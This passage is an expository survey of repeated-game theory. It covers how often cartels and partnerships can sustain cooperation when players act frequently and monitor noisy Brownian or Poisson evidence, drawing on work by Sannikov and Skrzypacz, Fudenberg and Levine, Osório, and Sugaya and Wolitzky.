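Both forces also operate in a smaller market, within a narrow range. *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) uses a duopoly in which each firm supplies either 3 or 4 units. The price each round is 12 minus total supply, plus a shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. Each firm expects to earn 2 a round if both supply 3, 0 if both supply 4, and 4 if it supplies 4 while the other supplies 3. The firms fix their output for one, two or three rounds at a time and see the price of every round. The interest rate is 10% a round.

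When the cut-off price is set to deter cheating as strongly as possible, the gain from cheating until the next decision, (1 − δ)g, compares with the expected punishment, δ(F′ − F)v, as follows.

| Rounds between decisions | Gain from cheating | Strongest deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.369 |
| 3 | 0.518 | 0.478 |

Collusion is an equilibrium only when the firms decide every second round. If they decide every round, they have too little evidence each time, and if they decide every third round, a firm that cheats profits for too long. The margins at one and two rounds are very small, so a slight change in the noise or the interest rate could alter the result in this market.

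### Why favours and side payments do not help

In the schemes considered so far, the firms all punish each other at once, which destroys profit. The lysine cartel turned to transfers between members after a target price had failed, but it had figures on each member's sales. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that transfers cannot sustain collusion if the firms observe only the market price.

They illustrate this with two firms that take turns supplying the whole monopoly quantity while the other supplies nothing. Only the idle firm is tempted to break the agreement by selling more, so the arrangement might deter it by making it wait longer for its turn whenever the price is low. But that delay rewards the active firm, which can extend its own turn by overproducing to make a low price more likely.

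The general argument takes only a few lines. Suppose each firm considers raising its output by the same small amount e. Let G₁ and G₂ be the flows of profit that the two firms would gain, and let w₁ and w₂ be their future payoffs, including any payments between them, which can depend on the price. To deter both deviations, the scheme must satisfy

rΔG₁ ≤ E[w₁ if both comply] − E[w₁ if one firm adds e]

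rΔG₂ ≤ E[w₂ if both comply] − E[w₂ if one firm adds e]

where E stands for the expected value. Because the price depends only on total supply, its distribution after a deviation is the same whichever firm deviated. The two conditions can therefore be added:

rΔ(G₁ + G₂) ≤ E[w₁ + w₂ if both comply] − E[w₁ + w₂ if one firm adds e]

A transfer moves payoff from w₁ to w₂ and leaves the sum unchanged, so it does not affect this condition. The firms can satisfy the condition only if their total future payoff falls after a low price, which amounts to a price war. Splitting the output unequally does not help either. With constant costs, the combined temptation G₁ + G₂ depends only on total output, so the requirement is identical to that for a symmetric scheme with the same total output, and it fails for the same reason when Δ is small. The upper bounds in the table for the linear market therefore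 apply to unequal arrangements and balanced payments too.

The firms could instead sign contracts to pay fines to an outsider after a low price. With unlimited fines, they could get as close as they liked to the monopoly profit at any period length by imposing enormous fines only after extremely low prices, much like Mirrlees's employer. But firms that react quickly again cannot collude if the fine in each period is capped or if they can pay only out of finite wealth.

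### The exception with limited capacity

Taking turns failed because the active firm could overproduce to force the price down, which it cannot do if it is already producing at full capacity. In an example from Sannikov and Skrzypacz, each firm's capacity equals the monopoly quantity and production is still costless. The firms alternate between producing at capacity and producing nothing, and after each period the active firm pays the idle one the monopoly quantity times the realised price.

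When both comply, this payment is the active firm's entire revenue. The active firm produces at capacity because producing less would reduce its revenue and raise the price, which would increase the payment it owed. The idle firm receives the whole industry's revenue in that period, and it would also keep the revenue from any secret sales of its own. Its income would then be total supply times the price, which is largest at the monopoly quantity, so it has no reason to add to the supply. In the next period the roles reverse. The firms earn the full monopoly profit with no price wars, however short the periods are.

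The firms may not need a court to enforce the payments. If the price used to calculate them is capped, the payments are of order √Δ, which is small when periods are short, and a firm that refused to pay would lose its share of monopoly profits forever. But the scheme does need actual payments, because promises of a longer turn as monopolist would not provide strong enough incentives. The range of future payoffs available for such promises shrinks faster than √Δ as periods get shorter.

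Capacity limits are the extreme case of rising production costs. More moderate cost increases do not help symmetric cartels. Sannikov and Skrzypacz also rule out collusion through unequal schemes and side payments if the cost of an extra unit rises at a steady or slowing rate as output grows. If it rises at an accelerating rate, a firm close to its limit may have little temptation to overproduce, and collusion may be possible. The exception is most relevant to industries where firms often run at full capacity and can pay one another without attracting attention.

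### Prices with memory and joint projects

In the basic model, each period's price is independent of the last, and the average price over a very short period can be hugely positive or negative. Real prices usually move gradually from where they were. Sannikov and Skrzypacz therefore also studied a price that drifts toward the level set by current supply. One version is

next price = current price + aΔ(P(Q) − current price) + noise

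where a is the speed of adjustment and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to √Δ.

In such a market, the price level can clearly show whether the firms are colluding. Sannikov and Skrzypacz plotted two simulated price paths, one with the Cournot quantities and one with the firms splitting the monopoly quantity, and the paths are easy to tell apart. Collusion is still impossible when the firms act frequently enough, because deterrence depends on how much a firm's current choice adds to the evidence, while the price level reflects what the firms have supplied over a long time. Overproducing for one short period changes the next price by an amount proportional to Δ, against noise proportional to √Δ. The ratio of the two is proportional to √Δ, as in the basic model, and this leads to the same excess of false positives.

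Here, today's output affects tomorrow's price even if nobody is colluding, so the "no agreement" benchmark is an equilibrium in which each firm's output depends only on the current price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that symmetric schemes cannot do better than the best equilibrium of this kind as Δ goes to zero. They only sketched the proof, and they assumed that such an equilibrium exists and that profits vary smoothly with the price.

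The theorem also applies to partners who should work more, not just to firms that should sell less. Suppose two partners choose their effort privately and share a profit that depends on the sum of their efforts plus Brownian noise. Each bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit, so without an agreement they work too little. If they watch the profit continuously and can adjust their effort at once, no scheme makes them work any more. Sannikov and Skrzypacz assume here that the cost of an extra unit of effort rises at a steady or increasing rate as effort increases. Unlike the plant's accidents, a smoothly fluctuating profit never gives the partners strong evidence.

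Later authors have found similar limits in projects that change as they progress. As *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) recounts, Georgiadis noted that in such projects with Brownian noise, symmetric schemes do no better than the symmetric equilibrium in which effort depends only on the project's current state. Guéron obtained a stronger result for a partnership in which players invest over time and observe each other with smooth noise. In that partnership, no equilibrium based on public evidence supports more investment than the players would make out of individual interest.

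### How much depends on the noise

Cooperation can also collapse when the noise is not exactly Brownian. Fudenberg and Levine considered signals in which the effect of cheating over a period of length Δ is proportional to Δ, and the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to Δ^α, with α = 1/2 for Brownian noise. In their model with a single long-lived player, cooperation disappears at high frequency for every α below 1. It survives at α = 1 because the noise shrinks in proportion to the effect, so a short period is as informative as a long one.

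Osório (2012), in *A Folk Theorem for Games when Frequent Monitoring Decreases Noise*, also reached the opposite conclusion from Sannikov and Skrzypacz, under the different assumption that a period's expected joint output depends on what the players chose at its start but not on how long the period lasts. Players who monitor each other at the highest frequency can then sustain cooperation.

The theorem also assumes that cheating lowers the average price but leaves its volatility unchanged, which Fudenberg and Levine call a knife-edge assumption. If cheating also made the price even slightly more volatile, patient players in their model could come close to full cooperation at high frequency. A Brownian signal also only approximates a total of separate transactions. Fudenberg and Levine later found that this approximation gives the right answer when each underlying event has two possible values,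 but can fail when events have three or more.

The theorem also assumes that each firm chooses a definite quantity after every history of prices, without secretly randomising. A firm that varied its output at random could use its private knowledge of what it had produced to test its rival more accurately. Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that such tests still produce false positives at a rate of order √Δ, but could not rule out every scheme of this sort. Rahman (2014), in *The Power of Communication*, later showed that firms in this kind of market can collude if they communicate.

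Firms would also have trouble agreeing to slow down. If each could see how quickly the other is able to change its output, they would choose an intermediate speed. But if each chose its speed in secret and expected the other to keep to a collusive agreement, each would want to be as fast as possible, because a faster firm can respond to the price while the other's output is still fixed. Both would then be fast, and they could not sustain the agreement.

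## Collective punishment, transfers and the kinds of information each can use

Cooperation is hard for a cartel that watches only a market price, because its evidence arrives continuously and doesn't show which firm overproduced. In *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz separated these two problems by studying what any two players can achieve when they act often and watch a steady flow of public evidence. As the time between actions shrinks, continuous (Brownian) evidence becomes useless for collective punishment but still works for transfers, while Poisson events work for both. Players who act fast can therefore cooperate using continuous evidence, provided it helps them tell whose conduct has changed.

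### Any steady flow of evidence has two parts

The theory assumes that, while the players' actions stay the same, the evidence from separate stretches of time is independent, and that stretches of equal length have the same distribution. Such evidence follows a Lévy process, which a standard theorem splits into a continuous Brownian part and a part made up of sudden jumps. Sannikov and Skrzypacz model the jumps as Poisson events. In their example, colluding chemical firms are tempted to offer secret discounts. The firms can follow futures prices almost continuously, and they occasionally see a large client choose a supplier.

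The players can change their actions only at intervals of Δ, but they observe the evidence continuously. Their actions affect the arrival rates of the events and the drift of the Brownian part, but not its volatility. The assumption about volatility matters a great deal.

### Why transfers still work

Suppose that a player gains a flow g by deviating, and that the deviation lowers the drift of a Brownian signal by d. The players agree to shift some future payoff after every period, in proportion to the surprise in the signal. If the signal rises by x more than expected, this player's future payoff goes up by rbx and the other's goes down by the same amount. If it rises by less than expected, the payoff moves the other way. Deviating for one period lowers the expected value of x by dΔ, so it costs the player rbdΔ and brings in about rΔg. The transfer deters the deviation if

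g ≤ bd

The period length cancels out. With transfers, players can use every observation. Honest players shift payoff back and forth by mistake after every period, but these mistakes average to zero and do not reduce the total payoff. Firms that can only start price wars must save them for rare, extreme prices, so they ignore most of what they observe.

Transfers cause a different kind of loss. The payoff pairs that two players can reach in equilibrium form a region whose outer edge may be curved. A step of size w along a tangent to the edge ends about κw²/2 outside the region, where κ is the curvature, and the players must give up that much payoff to return to it. Since the surprise x has variance σ²Δ, the loss per unit of time is proportional to rκb²σ². It does not grow as Δ shrinks, and it approaches zero as the players become patient.

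### Four restrictions that cost fast players almost nothing

Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that players who act frequently can ignore all but the simplest uses of their evidence. Each rule's deterrent effect is compared with the gain from deviating for one period, which is of order Δ. A rule whose deterrent effect shrinks faster than Δ becomes worthless as Δ approaches zero.

Players should use Brownian evidence only for transfers, because using it to destroy value leads to the same false positives that defeated the cartel. If players want to keep a worthwhile relationship, they can destroy value only of order Δ per period on average. When Brownian readings trigger that destruction, the resulting deterrence is smaller than order Δ^1.49999, but players need deterrence of order Δ. At Δ = 0.0001, Δ^1.49999 is about a hundredth of Δ.

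Partners should also respond to events separately from the Brownian signal. For example, punishing an accident more severely when revenue was low on the same day adds deterrence only of order Δ^(3/2). This is because an accident on a given day has a probability of order Δ, and a deviation changes the probabilities of that day's revenue readings only by order √Δ.

Several events in one period call for no special response, because their probability is of order Δ², as in the partnership that punished accidents.

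The last restriction is that transfers should be linear in the Brownian signal, so that a surprise twice as large transfers twice as much payoff. The loss from a transfer grows with the square of its size, so a given level of deterrence is achieved with the smallest loss when the transfer is proportional to how strongly the reading suggests a deviation. Over a short period, this is nearly proportional to the reading itself, because a typical surprise is of order √Δ and the first correction to the linear relationship is of order Δ. Extreme readings would justify a different rule, but they are too rare to affect behaviour.

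### The set of payoffs within reach

The four restrictions define a set of payoff pairs, which Sannikov and Skrzypacz call M. To find it, fix a weight for each player, N₁ and N₂, and ask how large the weighted total of their payoffs can be. Let u_i(a) be player i's payoff flow when the actions are a, m(a) the drift of the Brownian signal, and λ_y(a) the arrival rate of events of type y. The unknowns are the actions, each player's sensitivity b_i to the Brownian signal, and the jump J_i(y) in each player's future payoff when an event occurs. They should maximise

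N₁[u₁(a) + Σ λ_y(a)J₁(y)] + N₂[u₂(a) + Σ λ_y(a)J₂(y)]

subject to

N₁b₁ + N₂b₂ = 0

N₁J₁(y) + N₂J₂(y) ≤ 0 for every type of event y

u_i(a′) − u_i(a) ≤ b_i[m(a) − m(a′)] + Σ J_i(y)[λ_y(a) − λ_y(a′)] for every deviation a′ by either player i

The first constraint allows the Brownian signal only to transfer payoff between the players. The second allows an event to transfer or destroy payoff, but not to create it. The third makes every deviation unprofitable. Each pair of weights gives an upper bound on the weighted total of the players' payoffs, and M contains the payoffs that satisfy all these bounds. The calculation does not use the period length.

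Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that at any interest rate, once Δ is small enough, no equilibrium without secret randomising can give payoffs more than a trivial distance outside M. In nearly all games, patient players can reach any payoff inside M, however short the periods are. Impatient players may reach much less of M, because they can shift or destroy only a limited amount of future payoffs. For impatient players, Sannikov and Skrzypacz justified the first three restrictions but only conjectured the linearity restriction.

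### One partnership, three kinds of evidence

In a third business, the partners manage many small accounts, so their revenue is close to a Brownian signal. The expected payoffs are the same as in the plant with accidents and the business that prepares proposals. Each partner's share of revenue flows at an average rate of 8 if both partners work, 5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Each partner pays a fixed cost of 1, and working costs a further 5, so each has an expected payoff of 2 if both work.

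When both partners work, one who stops saves 5 and loses 3 in revenue, for a gain of 2. To prevent this, the partner's future payoff must rise by at least 2/3 for each unit of revenue, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. The same is true for the other partner. But under a transfer with equal weights, one partner gains what the other loses, so their future payoffs cannot both rise with revenue, and transfers based on revenue cannot make both partners work.

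A transfer that depends on revenue can make one partner work. Working alone brings a partner 4 more in revenue at a cost of 5, and a transfer with a sensitivity of 1/4 makes up the difference. The idle partner then has a sensitivity of −1/4, which cancels only a quarter of their share of revenue, so they still lose when revenue falls. Starting to work would bring them 3 more in revenue, worth 2.25 after the transfer, at a cost of 5, so they stay idle.

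| Evidence | Highest total if the partners are always treated alike | Highest total in M |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous revenue | 0 | 3 |
| Acceptances by clients (good news) | 0 | 3 |
| Accidents (bad news) | 3.67 | 3.67 |

The partners would earn 4 in total if both worked and no incentives were needed. Accidents are the only evidence here that can be used to keep both working, and punishing the accidents that happen even when both work loses 0.33. With continuous revenue, patient partners who take turns can earn close to 1.5 each.

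The order in which r and Δ go to zero matters here too. If the period length were fixed, partners could approach 2 each as they became more patient, even with continuous revenue, but M applies when the period shrinks first.

### Evidence that identifies the player

Common revenue fails because it changes in the same way whichever partner shirks. Now suppose the partners keep separate accounts, and a partner who stops working reduces revenue in their own account by 3 and leaves the other account unchanged. Written as a pair of changes in the two accounts, the first partner's deviation is (−3, 0) and the second's is (0, −3).

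For each unit by which the first account falls short of expectations, the partners can now shift 2/3 of a unit of future payoff from the first partner to the second. They can do the reverse when the second account falls short. A partner who shirks then loses 2 through the transfers, exactly as much as shirking gains. The other partner receives what the first loses, so the total doesn't change. Both can therefore work, and if they are patient they keep almost the full 4, however fast they interact. The lysine cartel had similar evidence in the monthly figures it collected on each company's sales.

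The general condition, identifiability, has two parts. Each deviation changes the drifts and arrival rates, and these changes form a list of numbers, or vector. Under individual full rank, no deviation by a player has the same effect on the evidence as a combination of that player's other deviations. Under pairwise identifiability, no combination of one player's vectors equals a combination of the other's, unless both are zero. If each player has only one deviation, the two vectors need only point along different lines. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that if both conditions hold for all actions, M contains every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least the reservation value, so the folk theorem still holds at high frequency.

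The condition can hold even when one partner's shirking affects both accounts. Suppose a partner who shirks reduces their own account by 3 and the other's by 2, perhaps because they share some clients. The vectors (−3, −2) and (−2, −3) still point along different lines, so the condition holds. But shirking now changes the difference between the accounts by 1 instead of 3, so the partners must triple the transfer per unit of difference to deter shirking. With the same noise in each account, the variance of the transfer and the loss from moving along a curved edge are both nine times as large.

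This loss would hardly matter to very patient partners, but it could decide whether cooperation is worthwhile for less patient ones. Fudenberg and Levine stress that the identifiability conditions in the original folk theorem for noisy monitoring are purely qualitative, and that the payoffs players can reach in the patient limit do not depend on how informative the signals are. They also report that Sannikov studied two players who act in continuous time on Brownian evidence, and found that payoffs can stay below full efficiency at a fixed interest rate. He proved a folk theorem for the limit as the rate goes to zero, under a somewhat stronger identifiability condition. Bernard and Frei (2016), in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, proved one for games with more than two players.

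### A firm whose customers do not come back

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, one long-lived player faces opponents who each play only once, so no opponent remains to receive a transfer later. The long-lived player could be a firm that is tempted to cut quality, and the opponents its customers, who buy only if they expect good quality. The firm earns π by selling good products, π + g by cutting quality while customers still buy, and 0 if nobody buys. After bad evidence, customers can stay away, which destroys value, but they cannot collect compensation in a later period.

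The firm can therefore earn at most π − g/(l − 1), the same formula as for partners who punish collectively. This maximum depends on the likelihood ratio l over short periods. Fudenberg and Levine summarised the best outcome at high frequency for six kinds of evidence.

| | Poisson events | Brownian signal, cheating changes its variance | Brownian signal, variance constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | Some cooperation | Full cooperation | None |
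| Good news | None | Some cooperation | None |

In the Brownian column with changing variance, "bad news" means cheating makes the signal more volatile, so extreme readings suggest cheating. "Good news" means cheating makes the signal less volatile. "Some cooperation" is possible only if the evidence is strong enough, as with the partners who punished accidents.

The column for constant variance explains Faingold and Sannikov's result that in continuous time such a firm can do no better than in a one-shot game, whatever the interest rate. The result requires both the Brownian signal and the short-lived opponents. Two long-lived players can use a Brownian signal for transfers, and a firm facing short-lived customers can use bad-news events to sustain cooperation. With both, the firm has only collective punishment available, and the Brownian signal is the one type of evidence that cannot support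 it.

### When cheating makes the signal more volatile

Over a short period, noise hides the effect of cheating on the average reading but not a change in volatility. If cheating raises the standard deviation by 10%, it does so whether the period is a minute or a month, and a reading five standard deviations from the average is equally strong evidence of cheating in both cases.

Suppose customers leave for good when a reading is more than z standard deviations above or below the average for an honest firm. The likelihood ratio is then

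l = Φ(−zσ_h/σ_c)/Φ(−z)

where σ_h and σ_c measure the volatility under honest conduct and cheating. If σ_c is larger, this ratio grows without limit as z increases, and Δ does not appear in it. Extreme readings are rare, so a strict cut-off deters only when the gain from cheating for one period is tiny, which is the case when periods are short. The table assumes π = 1, g = 0.5, an interest rate of 10% a year and a standard deviation 10% higher under cheating, and ignores any effect on the average.

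| Cut-off z | Likelihood ratio l | Firm's payoff | Longest period for which it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.63 | 17 days |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.85 | 1.3 days |
| 5 | 9.6 | 0.94 | 49 minutes |

Faster interaction helps here, almost as it does under perfect monitoring. Fudenberg and Levine proved that, at any interest rate, any increase in volatility lets the firm get arbitrarily close to the full payoff if interaction is frequent enough.

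But the periods may have to be unrealistically short. If cheating raised the standard deviation by 1% instead of 10%, the same calculation shows that the firm would get half of the full payoff only if periods lasted less than about 30 nanoseconds. For a firm that acts every hour or every day, a very small effect on volatility makes practically no difference, and the constant-variance result remains the better guide.

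When cheating makes the signal less volatile, readings close to the average suggest cheating. The likelihood ratio cannot exceed σ_h/σ_c, however narrow a band around the average the customers punish. With the payoffs in the table, cooperation is possible only if the signal is more than 1.5 times as volatile under honest conduct as under cheating. At twice the volatility, the firm's payoff can approach 0.5. The firm in Fudenberg and Levine's model has only two actions. They note that a firm with more actions might find a mixture of deviations that leaves the variance unchanged, but they had not worked out the consequences.

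### Watching the path or reading the total

Although effects on volatility can be powerful, Sannikov and Skrzypacz ruled them out because their players watch the whole path of the signal. Even a very short piece of a Brownian path contains infinitely many small movements, and someone who saw them all could calculate the volatility exactly. Any deviation that changed the volatility would therefore be detected at once, despite the noise. Fudenberg and Levine's players see the signal's level only at the start of each period, so they can never be sure what volatility produced it.

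The second assumption seems more realistic for most businesses. In *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals*, Fudenberg and Levine point out that firms may learn each other's revenue from annual or quarterly reports but seldom see a competitor's individual sales. The distinction matters much less when volatility is constant, because the total movement over a period then contains all the information about the drift that the path does.

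In both models, all players also observe the signal at the same moments. *Repeated games with asynchronous monitoring of an imperfect signal* (Fudenberg and Olszewski, 2011) instead lets each player observe it at random times that the others do not know. This can change the high-frequency results for Brownian signals but leaves those for Poisson events the same.

### The same limit from different events

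In a later paper, Fudenberg and Levine ask whether the Brownian approximation to a total of separate transactions contains enough information to predict how much cooperation is possible.

Suppose each event has only two possible values, as when a visitor to a car showroom either buys one car or leaves. The average then determines the variance. If honest conduct and cheating produce the same two possible values, and both totals approach Brownian signals, the volatilities must become equal. The firm then cannot cooperate at high frequency, as in the constant-variance model.

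The tie no longer holds when there are three possible values. In one of their examples, an honest firm sells one unit to a customer with probability 3/4, and none or two with probability 1/8 each. Cheating changes these probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the firm chooses its action separately for each customer, the suspicious outcomes are zero or two sales, which are twice as likely after cheating. With π = 1 and g = 0.5, the firm's payoff is then at most 0.5. If its action lasts for two customers and the public sees only total sales, totals of zero or four units are four times as likely after cheating, and the maximum payoff rises to 0.83. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of customers per period grows.

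Two processes with the same Brownian limit can also support very different payoffs. Suppose each event moves the signal up, down or not at all, and cheating makes movement less frequent. The moves are small and common in the first process below, and larger and rarer in the second. Their sizes are set so that, over many events, both totals have a variance of 2 per unit of time when players are honest and 1 under cheating.

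| | Probability of no movement, honest | Probability of no movement, cheating | Likelihood ratio | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, common moves | 1/11 | 6/11 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Larger, rarer moves | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 0 |

These payoffs apply when the players act after every event. If each period instead combined a great many events, the likelihood ratio would be at most √2 (about 1.41) in both cases, and neither could support cooperation. An observer who knew only the Brownian approximation could not tell which of these situations the players were in.

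Fudenberg and Levine constructed three-valued events whose volatilities become equal in the limit, yet the firm's payoff still approaches the full π. The difference in volatility shrinks slowly enough for the players to keep using it as interaction speeds up. So equal volatility in the limit does not rule out cooperation. Whether the Brownian model applies to a particular market is an empirical question.

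Sannikov and Skrzypacz are less worried about the approximation. If events are frequent and cheating changes their arrival rate only slightly, each event is weak evidence, so destroying value in response is very wasteful and deters little. They therefore expect many small Poisson events typically to behave like a Brownian signal, even when players act so fast that they never see two events in one period. They offer this as intuition, not as a theorem, and it concerns events whose frequency barely depends on conduct. In the three-valued examples, by contrast, a single event can be strong evidence.

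### Monitoring that becomes more precise with speed

Osório's folk theorem relies on the assumption that a period's expected joint output does not depend on its length. A deviation therefore has its full effect at once, whereas in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model the effect builds up over time. An early version, *Frequent Monitoring in Repeated Games under Brownian Uncertainty* (Osório-Costa, 2009), describes the actions as setting the starting point of the process, with noise added over time.

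If a deviation lowers the starting point by d, and the noise after a time Δ has standard deviation σ√Δ, the reading shifts by

d/(σ√Δ)

standard deviations. For the cartel that watches a price, the shift was d√Δ/σ. Cutting the period to a quarter of its length halves the cartel's shift and doubles Osório's. The gain from deviating shrinks with Δ as usual, so frequent players have less to deter and better evidence to deter it with. They need neither transfers nor identifiability. Osório-Costa found that even symmetric equilibria become efficient in the limit, and that payoffs rise as monitoring becomes more intense.

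The assumption suits cases where an action has its whole effect at once and the measurement deteriorates afterwards. For instance, a worker might set a machine to a certain level, and the reading might then drift until the next reset. The assumption does not suit a seller whose overproduction reaches the market gradually. It also implies that players who look twice as often learn far more per unit of time, rather than receiving the same information in smaller pieces.

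Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how quickly the evidence in each period improves or deteriorates as periods get shorter. *Brownian Signals* (2017) examines several such information structures at period lengths above zero. Its results depend crucially on how fast the quality of information changes relative to the incentives from discounting.

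## Comparing impatience with the rate at which information arrives

Shorter periods reduce the temptation to deviate, but they usually also reduce the evidence each period supplies. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023) gives an inequality comparing these two effects. It applies to any number of players, whether they see the same signals or different ones, and does not assume a particular model of how evidence accumulates. Its main requirement is that no signal proves a deviation outright.

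### The bound

In every equilibrium, for every player and every deviation,

g ≤ √[(δ/(1 − δ)) × χ² × Var]

Here g is the player's average gain per period from deviating. Because play may change over time, Sugaya and Wolitzky average over the whole game, giving earlier periods more weight, as discounting does. The occupation measure is their term for the resulting share of time the players spend on each combination of actions. Var is the variance of the player's payoff across those combinations.

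The remaining term, χ², is detectability, which measures how far a deviation changes the distribution of signals in one period. If signal y has probability p(y) when the player complies and p′(y) after a deviation, then

χ² = Σ p(y) × [(p(y) − p′(y))/p(y)]²

In the partnership where accidents happen once a year if both partners work and three times a year if one shirks, shirking for a day has a detectability of about 0.011. Detectability is zero for a deviation that leaves the signals unchanged, and it grows without limit as monitoring approaches perfection.

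The variance matters because players can respond to noisy signals only by changing what they do, which changes what they earn. If a player's payoff never varied, signals would have no consequences and could not deter anything.

Sugaya and Wolitzky derived the bound for a "blind" version of the game, in which a neutral mediator sees all the signals and privately recommends actions to the players, who see none of them. Players who know less have fewer ways to exploit what they know, so with the mediator they can sustain any outcome they could sustain by watching the signals themselves. If the bound rules out cooperation, the players therefore cannot restore it by distributing the same information differently.

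### Why the bound holds

The proof begins with a single period. A deviation brings in (1 − δ)g, so it must lower the player's expected future payoff by at least as much. Future payoffs depend on conduct only through the signals, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a change in the signals' probabilities can lower them. The result is

variance of the future payoff ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ)² × g²/χ²

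Evidence with half the detectability therefore requires twice the variance.

The next step adds up these requirements over time. If good signals raise a player's future payoff and bad ones lower it, the player must at some point actually receive more or less. Sugaya and Wolitzky keep track of this with the law of total variance, which separates the variation that players can already predict from the variation that new signals add. Payoffs have a limited range, so the variance cannot accumulate forever. Writing g_t, χ²_t and Var_t for the values in period t, they obtain

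δ × Σ δ^(t−1) Var_t ≥ (1 − δ) × Σ δ^(t−1) g_t²/χ²_t

The last step replaces the values for each period with averages over the whole game. The ratio g²/χ² is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least the ratio of the averages. This gives Var ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × g²/χ², which is the bound in another form.

Earlier bounds, which were found by limiting incentives one period at a time, were proportional to 1/(1 − δ), whereas this bound grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ). With daily periods and an interest rate of 10% a year, 1/(1 − δ) is about 3,650 and its square root is about 60. An arrangement can make one day's conduct matter a great deal only by making conduct on other days matter less.

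### Information per action and information per unit of time

How speed affects the bound depends on how detectability changes with Δ. When information arrives at a fixed rate, a Poisson event has a probability of order Δ, and a deviation changes that probability by an amount of order Δ. Detectability is then of order Δ²/Δ = Δ. For a Brownian signal, a deviation changes the probabilities of ordinary readings by order √Δ, and squaring this again gives Δ. If I is the detectability that accumulates per year, χ² is about IΔ and (1 − δ)/δ is about rΔ, so the bound becomes

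g ≤ √[(I/r) × Var]

The period length has cancelled out.

Sugaya and Wolitzky work out a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects alone earns 2 and the other earns −1. Each period produces a separate signal about each player, which matches the player's action with probability q. Defecting instead of cooperating always gains 1, and its detectability is (2q − 1)²/(q(1 − q)). The players' average payoff can then be at most

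max{1/2, 1 − (1/5) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²}

The table applies this formula at an interest rate of 10% a year. In the second column, each action produces a signal that is 60% accurate, however short the period. In the last two columns, information arrives at a fixed rate, with (2q − 1)² = 0.1Δ.

| Period length Δ (years) | Highest possible payoff if q = 0.6 for every action | Accuracy q with a fixed flow of information | Highest possible payoff with a fixed flow |
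|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.658 | 0.953 |
| 0.1 | 0.988 | 0.550 | 0.950 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.950 |

If every action is checked separately, faster interaction relaxes the bound in almost the same way as it relaxes the condition for cooperation under perfect monitoring, because players who act a hundred times a year also receive a hundred checks a year. If information instead arrives at a fixed rate, the same players divide one year's evidence into a hundred weak pieces, and the bound stays near 0.95. They can relax it by becoming more patient or by getting more information per year, but not by acting more often.

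The evidence for each action can also improve as periods get shorter, as in Osório's model, where frequent monitoring reduces noise, or it can deteriorate faster than Δ. In Fudenberg and Levine's family of signals, where the noise has a standard deviation proportional to Δ^α, the ratio of detectability to the discount rate 1 − δ is proportional to Δ^(1−2α). If α is below 1/2, the ratio falls to zero as Δ shrinks, and no arrangement can sustain cooperation at high frequency. If α is above 1/2, the ratio grows, so the information is sufficient when α is between 1/2 and 1. Fudenberg and Levine's long-lived player still fails to cooperate in that range because it cannot exchange transfers with short-lived opponents.

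### When the information is enough

Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse, which applies when all players see the same signals and the signals include a separate, independent piece of evidence about each player. The payoffs that improve on the one-shot equilibrium must be able to vary in as many independent directions as there are players, so that the group can reward or punish one player without treating all the others the same way. For some sufficiently large number k, two further conditions must hold:

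χ²/(1 − δ) > k for every deviation that always departs from the agreed action

p(y)/(1 − δ) > k for every signal y

Players can then reach any combination of payoffs that improves on the one-shot equilibrium, except those very close to the edge of what is feasible. The condition on p(y) rules out relying on extremely rare signals. Such a signal can be strong evidence, but the reward or punishment attached to it might have to be larger than any the players can provide.

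When information arrives at a fixed rate, both conditions reduce to an upper limit on r. Patient players can therefore cooperate however short the periods are. Sannikov and Skrzypacz had shown this for two players, and the converse extends it to larger groups.

The two results can place very different limits on r. In the fixed-flow prisoner's dilemma from the table, with very short periods, the bound rules out an average payoff of 0.9 if the interest rate exceeds 20% a year. Sugaya and Wolitzky's construction guarantees that payoff only if the rate is below about 0.12% a year. Between those rates, the general results do not show whether the players can achieve it. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the frequent-action limit at a fixed interest rate an edge case, because discounting and detectability vanish at the same speed and the outcome depends on the details of the game.

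The stricter requirement is more accurate for players who want nearly full cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that in games with finitely many actions, the shortfall from the best feasible payoffs cannot shrink appreciably faster than the square root of (1 − δ)/χ². To halve the shortfall, players need about four times as much information relative to their impatience.

### Enough information, but about whom?

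The bound alone would permit collusion in the duopoly where firms observe a market price. With the numbers used earlier, a standard deviation of 0.03 and an interest rate of 10%, the bound requires only that each firm's profit flow vary over time with a standard deviation of at least 0.0024, about 2% of the collusive profit.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem for these firms, because meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient for cooperation. The price contains plenty of information, but none about which firm overproduced. The converse avoids this problem by assuming separate evidence about each player.

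The bound must also allow for everything a mediator could achieve. Rahman (2014), in *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree*, proved that sufficiently patient players who communicate through a mediator can come close to full efficiency, even with Brownian noise and arbitrarily frequent actions.

How much it matters who sees the evidence depends on whether transfers are possible. In *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) found that when the evidence distinguishes one player's deviations from another's, patient players gain little from a mediator who keeps the signals secret. They attribute the large gains in the models of Pearce and colleagues and of Sannikov and Skrzypacz to the lack of evidence that makes this distinction.

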